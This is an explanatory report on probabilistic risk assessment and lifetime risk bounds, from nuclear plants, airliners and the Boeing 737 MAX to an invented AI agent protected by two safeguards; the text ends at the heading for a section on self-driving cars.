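# Lifetime risk bounds for deployed AI systems when failures are dependent, rare and changing

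## What probabilistic risk assessment is

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how often a complex engineered system will cause serious harm, and how bad that harm will be. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power stations in the 1970s and have since applied it to human spaceflight and offshore drilling. It is especially useful for accidents that have rarely or never happened, because their probability can't be estimated from past cases as insurers do for car crashes. The analyst therefore breaks such an accident into a chain of smaller, more common events (a pipe cracks, a pump does not start, an operator misreads a gauge), estimates the probability of each from experience, and combines the probabilities.

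Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of a rare event from the chances of the more common events that make it up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first analysis of this kind to cover whole power plants, illustrates the idea with a coin. Probably nobody has ever seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row. But one flip gives heads half the time, so the chance of fifty heads in a row is 0.5 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about one in a million billion.

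The same reasoning, applied to a system's service life, gives a lifetime risk bound, which is an upper limit on the probability of at least one failure during the entire deployment, given stated assumptions. Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical targets for the rates used in such a calculation.

### The three questions

"What is the risk?" is really three questions, according to a definition that Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981 and that the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) adopts. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? A homeowner might answer with a kitchen fire, a chance of one in a thousand per year and a ruined kitchen, then go on to burst pipes and burglars. Written as a formula, the risk is the whole list:

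R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c

Here Sᵢ is the i-th scenario, Lᵢ its likelihood and Xᵢ its consequences. The small c stands for "complete", meaning that the list must include all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. If a scenario is missing from the list, the total leaves out its risk, however likely it is.

The Fukushima plants in Japan show how much that letter matters. Their owner, TEPCO, had calculated about one core-damage accident per million reactor-years at full power (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Its analysts assessed each reactor separately and assumed that a unit without power could draw on its neighbour. They also considered only accidents that begin inside the plant. The National Research Council notes that after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi got no power from neighbouring units.

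### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators had earlier judged reactors by the worst case they could reasonably foresee. *Modeling the Risk of U.S. Offshore Oil & Gas Exploration-Well Drilling* (Boyer, Cross and colleagues, 2018) explains that an applicant had to show that the plant could cope with a large break in a cooling pipe, together with the loss of outside power and the most damaging single equipment failure. This requirement made plants sturdy, but it didn't show how often anything would go wrong.

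In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. He planned to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and add them up, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. About 60 people worked for three years on two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, at a cost of about four million dollars. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By then, commercial reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which was far too short a record to check the estimate directly.

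Boyer and colleagues report that the study also found that small leaks and routine upsets that force a shutdown contributed more to the frequency of core damage than the large pipe break that had preoccupied regulators. These smaller events happen more often and strain the safety systems in different ways.

The study had a rough reception, as Tom Wellock, historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts in the NRC's short history of the same name, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and objected that the executive summary ignored the uncertainty in its own estimates. The NRC disavowed that summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later and began to look like a vindication of the study, which had named small losses of coolant and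 operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. Both played a part in the accident. The method slowly came back into use.

### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. The first, the event tree, runs forward from an initiating event, such as a large pipe break. The analyst lists, in time order, the systems that affect the outcome: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity, and the containment building. At each system the path splits into success and failure. Four systems give sixteen paths, but the other three systems can't work without power, so the eight paths on which power fails collapse into one, leaving nine.

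A fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as the loss of electric power to the safety systems, and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or with an AND gate if they must all occur together, and extends each branch until it reaches a failure whose rate is known.

The power supply makes a small worked example. The safety systems need alternating current to drive them and direct current to control them, so losing either one is enough: an OR gate. Alternating current can come from the outside grid or from diesel generators on the site, so losing it takes both failures: an AND gate. Suppose the grid fails with probability 0.02 when the plant needs it, and the diesels with probability 0.05. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the AND gate multiplies them:

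0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

Let direct current also fail with probability 0.001. For small numbers the OR gate simply adds:

0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

The exact answer is slightly lower, because the sum double-counts the case in which both supplies fail. The values of 0.001 and the total come from the NRC study's illustration, but the grid and diesel figures are invented.

This result goes into an event tree. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling fails with probability 0.003 even when it has power.

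| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails, so cooling fails too | 0.0001 × 0.002 | 0.0000002 |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.003 | about 0.0000003 |
| Power and cooling both work | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.997 | about 0.0001 |

The first two rows end in a melted core. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) states that the likelihood of an outcome is the sum of the likelihoods of all the sequences that lead to it, so this pipe break melts a core about once in two million reactor-years. A real assessment repeats this analysis for every initiating event on the list, and includes human mistakes and maintenance errors as well as broken hardware.

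### Basic terms

Risk analysts have not always used terms the same way. According to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), some have counted a fire inside the plant as an "internal event" and others have not. A few terms therefore need to be defined before any calculation starts.

A *failure* is the defined harmful event whose probability the analyst wants to bound. The glossary in the engineering textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* treats failure as meaningless without a performance specification. For example, a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has clearly failed, but one that goes off because of burnt toast has failed only if its specification covers false alarms.

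An *exposure unit* is the unit over which an analyst counts failures, such as a flight hour, a reactor-year or a task. The choice of unit can change how risky something looks. Someone who drives 30,000 miles a year may have fewer accidents per mile than someone who drives only occasionally, but more per year.

The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per exposure unit. It is not quite a probability, because it can exceed one. For example, a careless typist may average two errors a page. This report is concerned with rare failures, for which the rate is nearly equal to the chance of a failure in any given unit. A careful typist who averages one error in a thousand pages has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error on any given page.

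A rate is also an average over a particular mix of exposures. In 1967 about one American in 10,000 died from a fall. According to the NRC study, this figure was right for hardly anyone, because the rate was 7.5 in 10,000 for people aged 65 and over and 0.3 in 10,000 for everyone younger. If the mix changes, so does the average, even if the rate within each group stays the same.

Two failures are *independent* if knowing that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. Two alarm clocks with their own batteries fail almost independently, but two plugged into the same wall socket do not, since a power cut stops both. The multiplication at the AND gate above is valid only for independent failures, and Rasmussen's team warned that assuming independence everywhere leads to serious errors.

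Finally, probabilistic risk assessment distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from chance variation between one exposure and the next. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing which description of the system is true. A commuter who knows that the bus runs late one day in ten still has aleatory uncertainty about whether it will be late today. A newcomer who doesn't know whether it runs late one day in ten or one in two also has epistemic uncertainty. A few months of riding the bus would show the newcomer which rate is right, but neither rider could then say whether the bus will be late on a given day. The NRC makes the same distinction with a relief valve. How many times the valve works before it fails is a matter of chance, while more evidence could reveal its true failure rate. Doubt about whether the analyst has built the right model is also epistemic.

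This second kind was large in the 1975 study, where the plausible values for a typical component's failure rate spanned a factor of 10 or 100. The team therefore gave each component a range instead of a single value, and had a computer draw from those ranges many times to see how much the final answer varied.

### Why an AI system is harder to assess

A valve has few ways to fail. It can stick open, stick shut or leak, and maintenance records show how often each happens. Analysts have much less information about how a deployed AI system can fail and how often it does.

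Rasmussen's team admitted that nobody can prove a list of accident scenarios complete, but physics limited what their list had to cover. Large amounts of radioactivity escape only if the fuel melts, and fuel melts only if it produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. The team reduced about 130,000 potential accident sequences to 78 by striking out those that were physically meaningless, and then those too improbable to affect the total. Nobody has found a comparable condition that every serious failure of a general-purpose AI agent must meet. An agent might delete a database, send money to a fraudster or leave a security hole in a program, and these failures have little in common beyond being unwanted.

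The analyst also cannot break a modern AI model down into parts with known failure rates. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) defines a system as an interacting collection of discrete elements and advises breaking it down to components for which failure data exist. An AI model consists of billions of numbers that an optimisation procedure fits to data, and no individual number has a failure rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that this process leaves developers without a complete blueprint of the model's internal logic.

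Probabilistic risk assessment is meant for systems that have not yet had the failure in question, as reactors had no history of meltdowns. But the reactor team could use data from similar pumps and valves that had already served for years in coal-fired power stations and chemical plants. There is no such earlier data for the inner workings of a newly trained model.

The inputs also differ, because a valve's designer can specify the range of temperatures and pressures of the water or steam passing through it, while an AI agent receives whatever users, web pages and other programs send. Some of the senders are hostile and learn from their mistakes. Touzet and colleagues use the example of an AI model that detects phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail uses those failures to plan the next one, so the attempts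 are neither independent nor alike. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their probabilities because they found no convincing way to estimate it, but people routinely try to break AI systems that are open to the public.

Copying creates a further difficulty, because a flaw in one copy of a model is in all of them. Two pumps from one factory differ a little in their castings and wear, whereas two copies of a model contain exactly the same numbers. For the same reason, a test of one copy is informative about all of them.

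A reactor runs for decades, while developers may replace an AI model after a few months. Vesely and colleagues hold that a changed design is a new system and needs its own analysis. Applied strictly, that rule would require a new analysis after every update. Even for reactors, Rasmussen's team advised against extending their results beyond 100 plants and about five years. They expected later plants to be safer, whereas an AI update could make a system safer or less safe.

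### The example deployment

Touzet and colleagues nevertheless think event trees and fault trees can be used for AI. The trees are easiest to draw for the system around the model, which has separate parts to name. In an invented example, an AI agent does 1 million tasks a year for five years. Before release, its developers tested it on 30,000 tasks and saw no dangerous action. In use, it has two safeguards, and each misses 1% of dangerous actions. A safeguard is any layer meant to stop a dangerous action from causing harm, such as a filter, a monitor or a human check.

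The exposure unit is one task, and a failure is a dangerous action that neither safeguard stops. The fault tree is a single AND gate with three branches: the agent attempts something dangerous, the first safeguard misses it, and the second safeguard misses it. The only evidence for the first branch is the clean test record of 30,000 tasks, about eleven days of the agent's work. The evidence for the other two is the 1% figures, which apply to each safeguard alone and don't show whether both tend to miss the same actions.

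## Converting a failure rate into a lifetime bound

A failure rate applies to one exposure unit, but a system may go through millions of units in its service life. To convert the rate into a lifetime bound, an analyst needs the number of units and an assumption about whether failures in different units are independent.

### Independent periods

It is easiest to begin with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If a system fails in one period with probability p, it gets through that period with probability 1 − p. If the periods are independent, it gets through all n of them with probability 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

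P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, someone who rolls a die four times has a 1 − (5/6)⁴ chance of seeing at least one six, or about 52%. Adding 1/6 four times gives 67%, which is too high because it counts a sequence with two sixes twice.

When p is tiny and n is huge, a simpler formula does almost as well. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and for small p only the first term matters. So (1 − p)ⁿ is nearly exp(−np), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and

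P ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

The product np is the expected number of failures over the system's lifetime. A thousand units, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure, carry the same risk as a million units, each with a one-in-a-billion probability, because np is 0.001 in both cases.

The approximation is always slightly below the exact value, which matters if the result is meant to be an upper limit. For the die, it gives 49% instead of 52%. For a failure with a one in 100 million chance in each of five million trials, the difference is less than one in a billion.

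| Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 1.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 30 | above 99.99% |

When the expected number of failures over a lifetime is small, the chance of at least one failure is nearly equal to it. As the expected number grows, the chance falls further below it. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of a million uses has one expected failure but only a 63% chance of having any, since some lifetimes contain more than one failure and others contain none.

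### Rates that vary over time

Many systems fail more often at some times than at others. The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the failure rate at time t for a system that has not yet failed. To use it, the analyst cuts the service life into slices so short that h(t) hardly changes within one. In a slice of length Δt, a system that is still working fails with probability of about h(t)Δt and survives with probability of about exp(−h(t)Δt). Multiplying the survival chances of all the slices adds up their exponents, and as the slices shrink that sum becomes an integral:

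P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the area under the graph of the hazard rate from the start of service to its end, T. Suppose a new boiler breaks down at a rate of 0.02 per month during its first six months and 0.005 per month during the next 54. The area is 6 × 0.02 + 54 × 0.005 = 0.39, so the chance of at least one breakdown in five years is about 32%. A boiler that became less reliable with age would have the same five-year risk if the area were the same. With a constant rate, the area is the rate times the length of service, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

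### The union bound

The formulas in terms of np assume independent periods, and that is a doubtful assumption for a single aircraft's flights or a single AI model's tasks. The *union bound* does without it. If p₁ is the probability of a failure in the first period, p₂ in the second, and so on, then

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The proof groups the lifetimes that contain a failure by the period in which the first failure happens. Each such lifetime has exactly one first failure, so the groups do not overlap and their probabilities add up to the lifetime risk. Every lifetime in the period 7 group has a failure in period 7, so that group's probability is at most p₇. The same is true for every other period, so the lifetime risk can't exceed the sum of the per-period failure probabilities, however the periods are related.

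Dependence between periods can put the true lifetime risk far below the bound, but never above it. For example, if three periods each have a 1% chance of failure, the bound is 3%. The lifetime risk is 1% if a single cause produces a failure in all three periods or in none, 2.97% if the periods are independent, and 3% if a failure in one period rules out a failure in the others.

The union bound stops being useful once the sum reaches 1, because no probability can exceed 1. It also assumes that each period's probability is correct. If an analyst calculated that probability by multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards that tend to fail together, the sum will be too low.

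### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

American rules for large airliners classify a failure condition as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of each such condition should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains the origin of this number.

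It goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that about 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking a design against that total was a problem, however. As the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, the older guidance of Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, points out, nobody can say whether an aircraft meets the target until someone has analysed all its systems together. The British therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

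10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The union bound justifies dividing the total of one in 10 million equally among 100 conditions. If each condition has a probability of at most one in a billion, the probability that at least one occurs is at most one in 10 million, even if the conditions are dependent. The assumption that there are 100 conditions is much less well supported, and the JAA guidance concedes that it is arbitrary. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would pass every individual test, but the probabilities would add up to five times the intended total.

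The limits allow less severe failures to happen more often. The last column below shows what each limit would permit, for a single failure condition, in a fleet that flies 300 million hours in total (for instance, 5,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each).

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Expected in 300 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
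| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 30 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 |

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and a calculated value of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The circular also states that these values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

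### Averaging over flights

An aircraft's risk varies between flights and within each flight, so the circular sets out four steps for reducing it to a single average. The analyst first defines an average flight, with a typical length and typical phases such as take-off, cruise and landing. The analyst then calculates the probability of the failure condition on one such flight, using the formula with the integral if a part's failure rate varies between phases. The third step is to average that probability over many flights, and the fourth is to divide the result by the average flight's length in hours.

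The averaging over many flights is there because of hidden failures. Suppose a flight lasts two hours and a catastrophe requires two parts to fail independently. The working part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 0.00002 per flight. Its backup fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 flights. The chance that the backup has already failed is close to zero just after a test and climbs to 0.0002 just before the next one, so it averages 0.0001. The average risk is then

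0.00002 × 0.0001 = 0.000000002 per flight

or one in a billion per flight hour, exactly at the limit. (The figures are invented.) The passengers on the last flight before the test face about twice that average, and those on the first flight face far less.

The component rates in this calculation should be what the circular calls mature constant rates, which apply after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Airlines can keep most parts in that period by replacing them on schedule.

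### Whole fleets

One catastrophic condition at its limit gives an expected 0.3 accidents in 300 million flight hours, or a 26% chance of at least one. A hundred such conditions give an expected 30 accidents, and at least one is practically certain. The figure of 30 is an upper bound rather than a forecast, because it assumes that there are 100 conditions and that every one is at its limit.

Still, the 26% chance fits poorly with the FAA's verbal definition, under which a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur in the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type. The circular also allows a calculated value of up to three times the limit to count as "on the order of" one in a billion, which would raise the chance to 59%. The definition covers a whole fleet but the limit applies to each flight hour, so an aircraft that sells well can keep meeting the limit while the chance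 of an accident somewhere in the fleet goes up.

Nuclear power has fewer units and a higher rate for each. The NRC has long used a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. If 400 reactors, roughly the number in the world, each ran for 40 years at that rate, they would accumulate 16,000 reactor-years:

16,000 × 0.0001 = 1.6 expected accidents

1 − exp(−1.6) = about 80%

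The chance falls to 55% at the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of 1 in 20,000, and to 1.6% at the 1 in a million that TEPCO had calculated for its plants before the Fukushima accident.

The union bound is uninformative for the first of these because 1.6 is more than 1, so the 80% depends on assuming independence. If one earthquake can damage three cores at the same site, the accidents come in clusters. The expected number of damaged cores stays at 1.6, but the chance of at least one is lower. Core damage is also distinct from harm to the public. The NRC estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and the illness and economic loss that follow, in separate and less precise stages of analysis.

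### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given the flight-control software MCAS a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that reminded pilots of a recovery procedure but did not mention MCAS. According to FlightGlobal, the agency completed an analysis of the remaining risk on 3 December.

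The method multiplies a chain of factors. In the notation of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft revision of the guide for such analyses, fleet risk is

F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR

F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, U the hours each aircraft flies per day, T the number of days and Σ the number of aircraft. CP is the probability that the fault leads to a crash, and FIR the proportion of people on board who die in the crash. Multiplying F, U, T and Σ gives the expected number of faults. Multiplying that by CP and FIR gives the expected number of crashes, where a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half a crash.

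The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life, with 2,921 deaths, if Boeing did not fix MCAS, as The Columbian reported in 2022. The FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one flight crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. In fault-tree terms, an AND gate joined the sensor's failure to the crew's, meaning that both had to fail for an accident to occur.

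*The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, objected at a hearing that the result did not meet the one-in-a-billion criterion. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 crashes come to about 36 per billion flight hours, far above that criterion.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. There was a logic to this. The 15.4 crashes belonged to a fleet of thousands flying for decades, and the decision concerned a few hundred aircraft for some months. The draft handbook has analysts calculate how long a fleet can fly before its expected number of crashes reaches 0.02. The fleet grew from about 240 aircraft at the first crash to 387 by March 2019, an average of about 312. Over a full life, the predicted rate was

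15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) = 0.000107 crashes per aircraft-year

At that rate, 312 aircraft would take about seven months to reach 0.02.

On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in strikingly similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. How surprising should this have been to someone who believed the analysis? In five months, 312 aircraft accumulate 130 aircraft-years:

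130 × 0.000107 = 0.014

So the analysis put the probability of a second crash within five months at about 1.4%, or 0.9% with a fleet life of 45 years. The committee's report converted the 15.4 accidents into one every two years, but that is the rate for the full fleet of 4,800. The same analysis predicted one crash in about 30 years for the fleet then flying.

The second crash suggests that the analysis was too optimistic, although DeFazio told the hearing that the crash had shown it to be correct. Under the analysis, a crash so soon was very unlikely. The assumption about crews is an obvious possible source of the error, because the predicted number of crashes is proportional to it.

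| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash within five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 13% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 50% |

After the second crash, someone who had considered the first and last rows equally plausible should have favoured the last by about 36 to 1. But a single crash cannot show which factor was wrong. The sensors may have failed more often than the analysts assumed, or the crash may have happened despite having only a 1.4% chance.

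The committee's report describes a Boeing test pilot who, in a simulator in 2012, took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he asked several FAA pilots how often crews would fail, received wildly different estimates, and settled on 1 in 100. The FAA's own certification circular states that quantifying crew errors is not feasible at present. The draft handbook recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for uncertain inputs, particularly those that depend on human reliability.

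The aircraft's actual record also looked much worse than the prediction. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry officials' unofficial estimate of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time regulators grounded the aircraft. At four flights a day per aircraft, the FAA's analysis implied about one per 14 million flights. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the record includes the Lion Air crash, which preceded the directive and prompted the analysis.

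### The example deployment

The same calculation applies to the invented AI agent, with its five million tasks and two safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous actions. Let it attempt a dangerous action in 1 task out of 10,000, which is about the highest rate that its clean record on 30,000 test tasks leaves plausible. If the safeguards miss actions independently, both miss the same one with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The failure rate is

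0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001 per task

or one in 100 million. Over five million tasks, this gives

5,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.05 expected failures

1 − exp(−0.05) = 4.9%

Over five years, the agent attempts about 500 dangerous actions. The first safeguard misses about five of them, and the second has a 1% chance of missing each of those five.

The union bound gives 5%, so allowing for any dependence between tasks raises the bound by only a tenth of a percentage point. Both figures also assume that the two safeguards fail independently, that the agent attempts dangerous actions in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and that none of this changes for five years. These assumptions matter far more than independence between tasks.

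To bring the lifetime risk down to 1%, the developers would need a failure rate of about one in 500 million tasks, or they could keep the present rate and stop using the system after about a million tasks, which is the first year's work.

### The exposure unit and growing use

The example counts tasks, but it could have counted hours of work or individual actions. The choice of unit affects the lifetime risk only if the deployment changes. Otherwise, the larger number of smaller units offsets their lower failure rate.

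Aviation has a rule for one version of this problem, in which a failure can only do harm in one phase of a flight, such as landing. Suppose such a failure has a probability of four in a billion per landing. Averaged over a four-hour flight, that is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. Over an eight-hour flight the average would be half that, though the landing is no safer. Under the FAA circular, the analyst therefore divides the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length, so this failure counts as four in a billion per hour and exceeds the limit.

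An AI agent's tasks can differ in the same way. Suppose the agent can do serious damage only in tasks where it changes live data, and one task in ten does so. An average of 1 dangerous action in 10,000 tasks then means 1 in 1,000 live-data tasks. If customers come to trust the agent and half of its tasks involve live data, the average rises to 5 in 10,000 and the lifetime risk rises from 4.9% to 22%, although the agent behaves as before in each kind of task. An analyst who counted only live-data tasks would have found the same failure rate throughout, but more exposures.

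Longer tasks have a similar effect. If a typical task grows from 20 actions to 200, and each action is as risky as before, the failure rate per task rises tenfold and the lifetime risk rises to 39%. Hours would be a poor unit for this agent because a faster computer lets it do more tasks, and so attempt more dangerous actions, in each hour. The most useful unit is the one whose failure rate is least likely to change when people use the system differently.

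Even with a well-chosen unit, the number of units must be forecast. The 737 MAX analysis needed a forecast for aircraft, and the example deployment needs one for tasks. Its lifetime risk of 4.9% assumes a steady million tasks a year. If use grows by 50% a year instead, the agent does about 13 million tasks in five years and the risk is 12%. If use doubles every year, it does 31 million tasks, more than half of them in the final year, and the risk is 27%. The 4.9% covers only the first five million tasks, which the agent would then finish halfway through the third year.

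## Bounding a failure rate from tests with few or no failures

The example deployment's 4.9% lifetime risk assumes that the agent attempts a dangerous action in at most 1 task out of 10,000, but nobody has measured the true rate. The agent attempted none in 30,000 test tasks, which makes high rates implausible but doesn't show that the rate is zero. An agent that attempts one in every million tasks would probably pass the same test. A short calculation shows which rates are implausible.

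### The rule of three

Suppose the agent attempts a dangerous action with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks. Its chance of getting through n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30,000 tests, this gives

| True rate of dangerous actions | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
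| 1 in a million | 97% |

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular adverse event in more than 30 operations. At 30 operations the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For the agent's 30,000 tasks, both give about 1 in 10,000.

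A different confidence level changes only the 3 in 3/n. The limit is 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Using 99% would raise the example's lifetime bound from 4.9% to 7.4%.

The method also works when the tests turn up a few failures. With one dangerous action, the upper limit is the rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing one or none. That rate is about 4.7/n, and with two dangerous actions it is 6.3/n. One dangerous action in 30,000 tasks would put the limit at about 1 in 6,300 and the lifetime bound at 7.6%. This assumes that the developers don't change the agent. If they fix the fault, they have a different agent, and how much of the old record still applies is a separate problem.

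### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, or a 5% chance that the system will fail.

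How much to trust a test with no failures depends partly on what kind of agents a laboratory tends to build, and the confidence level does not account for this. Suppose a careless laboratory builds 1,000 agents, all with a failure rate slightly above 1 in 10,000, and tests each on 30,000 tasks. About 50 of them will have no failures. For each of these, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and all 50 claims will be wrong. If a careful laboratory runs the same test on 1,000 agents that all have a failure rate of 1 in a million, about 970 will have no failures, and the same claim will be right for all of them.

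The lifetime bound inherits this limitation. Stated in full, the claim is that, with 95% confidence in the agent's test results, the chance of at least one failure in five years is at most 4.9%, provided that the other assumptions hold. (The 4.9% and the 5% are close only by coincidence.)

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

The rule of three converts a target failure rate into a required amount of testing. To support aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour at 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer running day and night would take about 340,000 years to complete those hours, and a thousand computers would take about 340 years.

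Two papers from 1993 argued that software cannot be shown to have a very low failure rate without impractically long tests. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, an average of once every 10 billion hours. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years.

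In practice, developers fix each fault they find and continue testing, so failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating this improvement to the target for six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but testers would wait an average of 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

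Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures, 70 times as long. Testers tend to find the frequent bugs first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

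They also asked what a person with no prior opinion of a program should conclude when it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

We can give a system an even chance of running another billion hours without failure only if it has already run a billion hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the problem is a lack of evidence, which better statistical methods can't supply.

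They describe two ways to deal with this. A regulator can accept software on other grounds, such as good development practice, as aviation regulators did. Or engineers can design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed an analyst to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

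Computers have since become much faster, and simulated testing can go much further. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this and note that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they expect other doubts to become the main limit on confidence, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results detects every wrong answer.

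Those doubts apply to AI agents because developers can run thousands of copies side by side. If the marking program in the example missed half of all dangerous actions, 30,000 tasks with no recorded failures would provide only as much evidence as 15,000 perfectly marked ones, and the lifetime bound would be 9.5%.

The example's failure rate of one in 100 million tasks is far too low to test directly. Showing it by running the agent and its safeguards together would take 300 million tasks without a failure, or 300 years of the agent's work. The developers instead test the agent on 30,000 tasks and multiply its failure rate by the safeguards' miss rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

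### Self-driving cars

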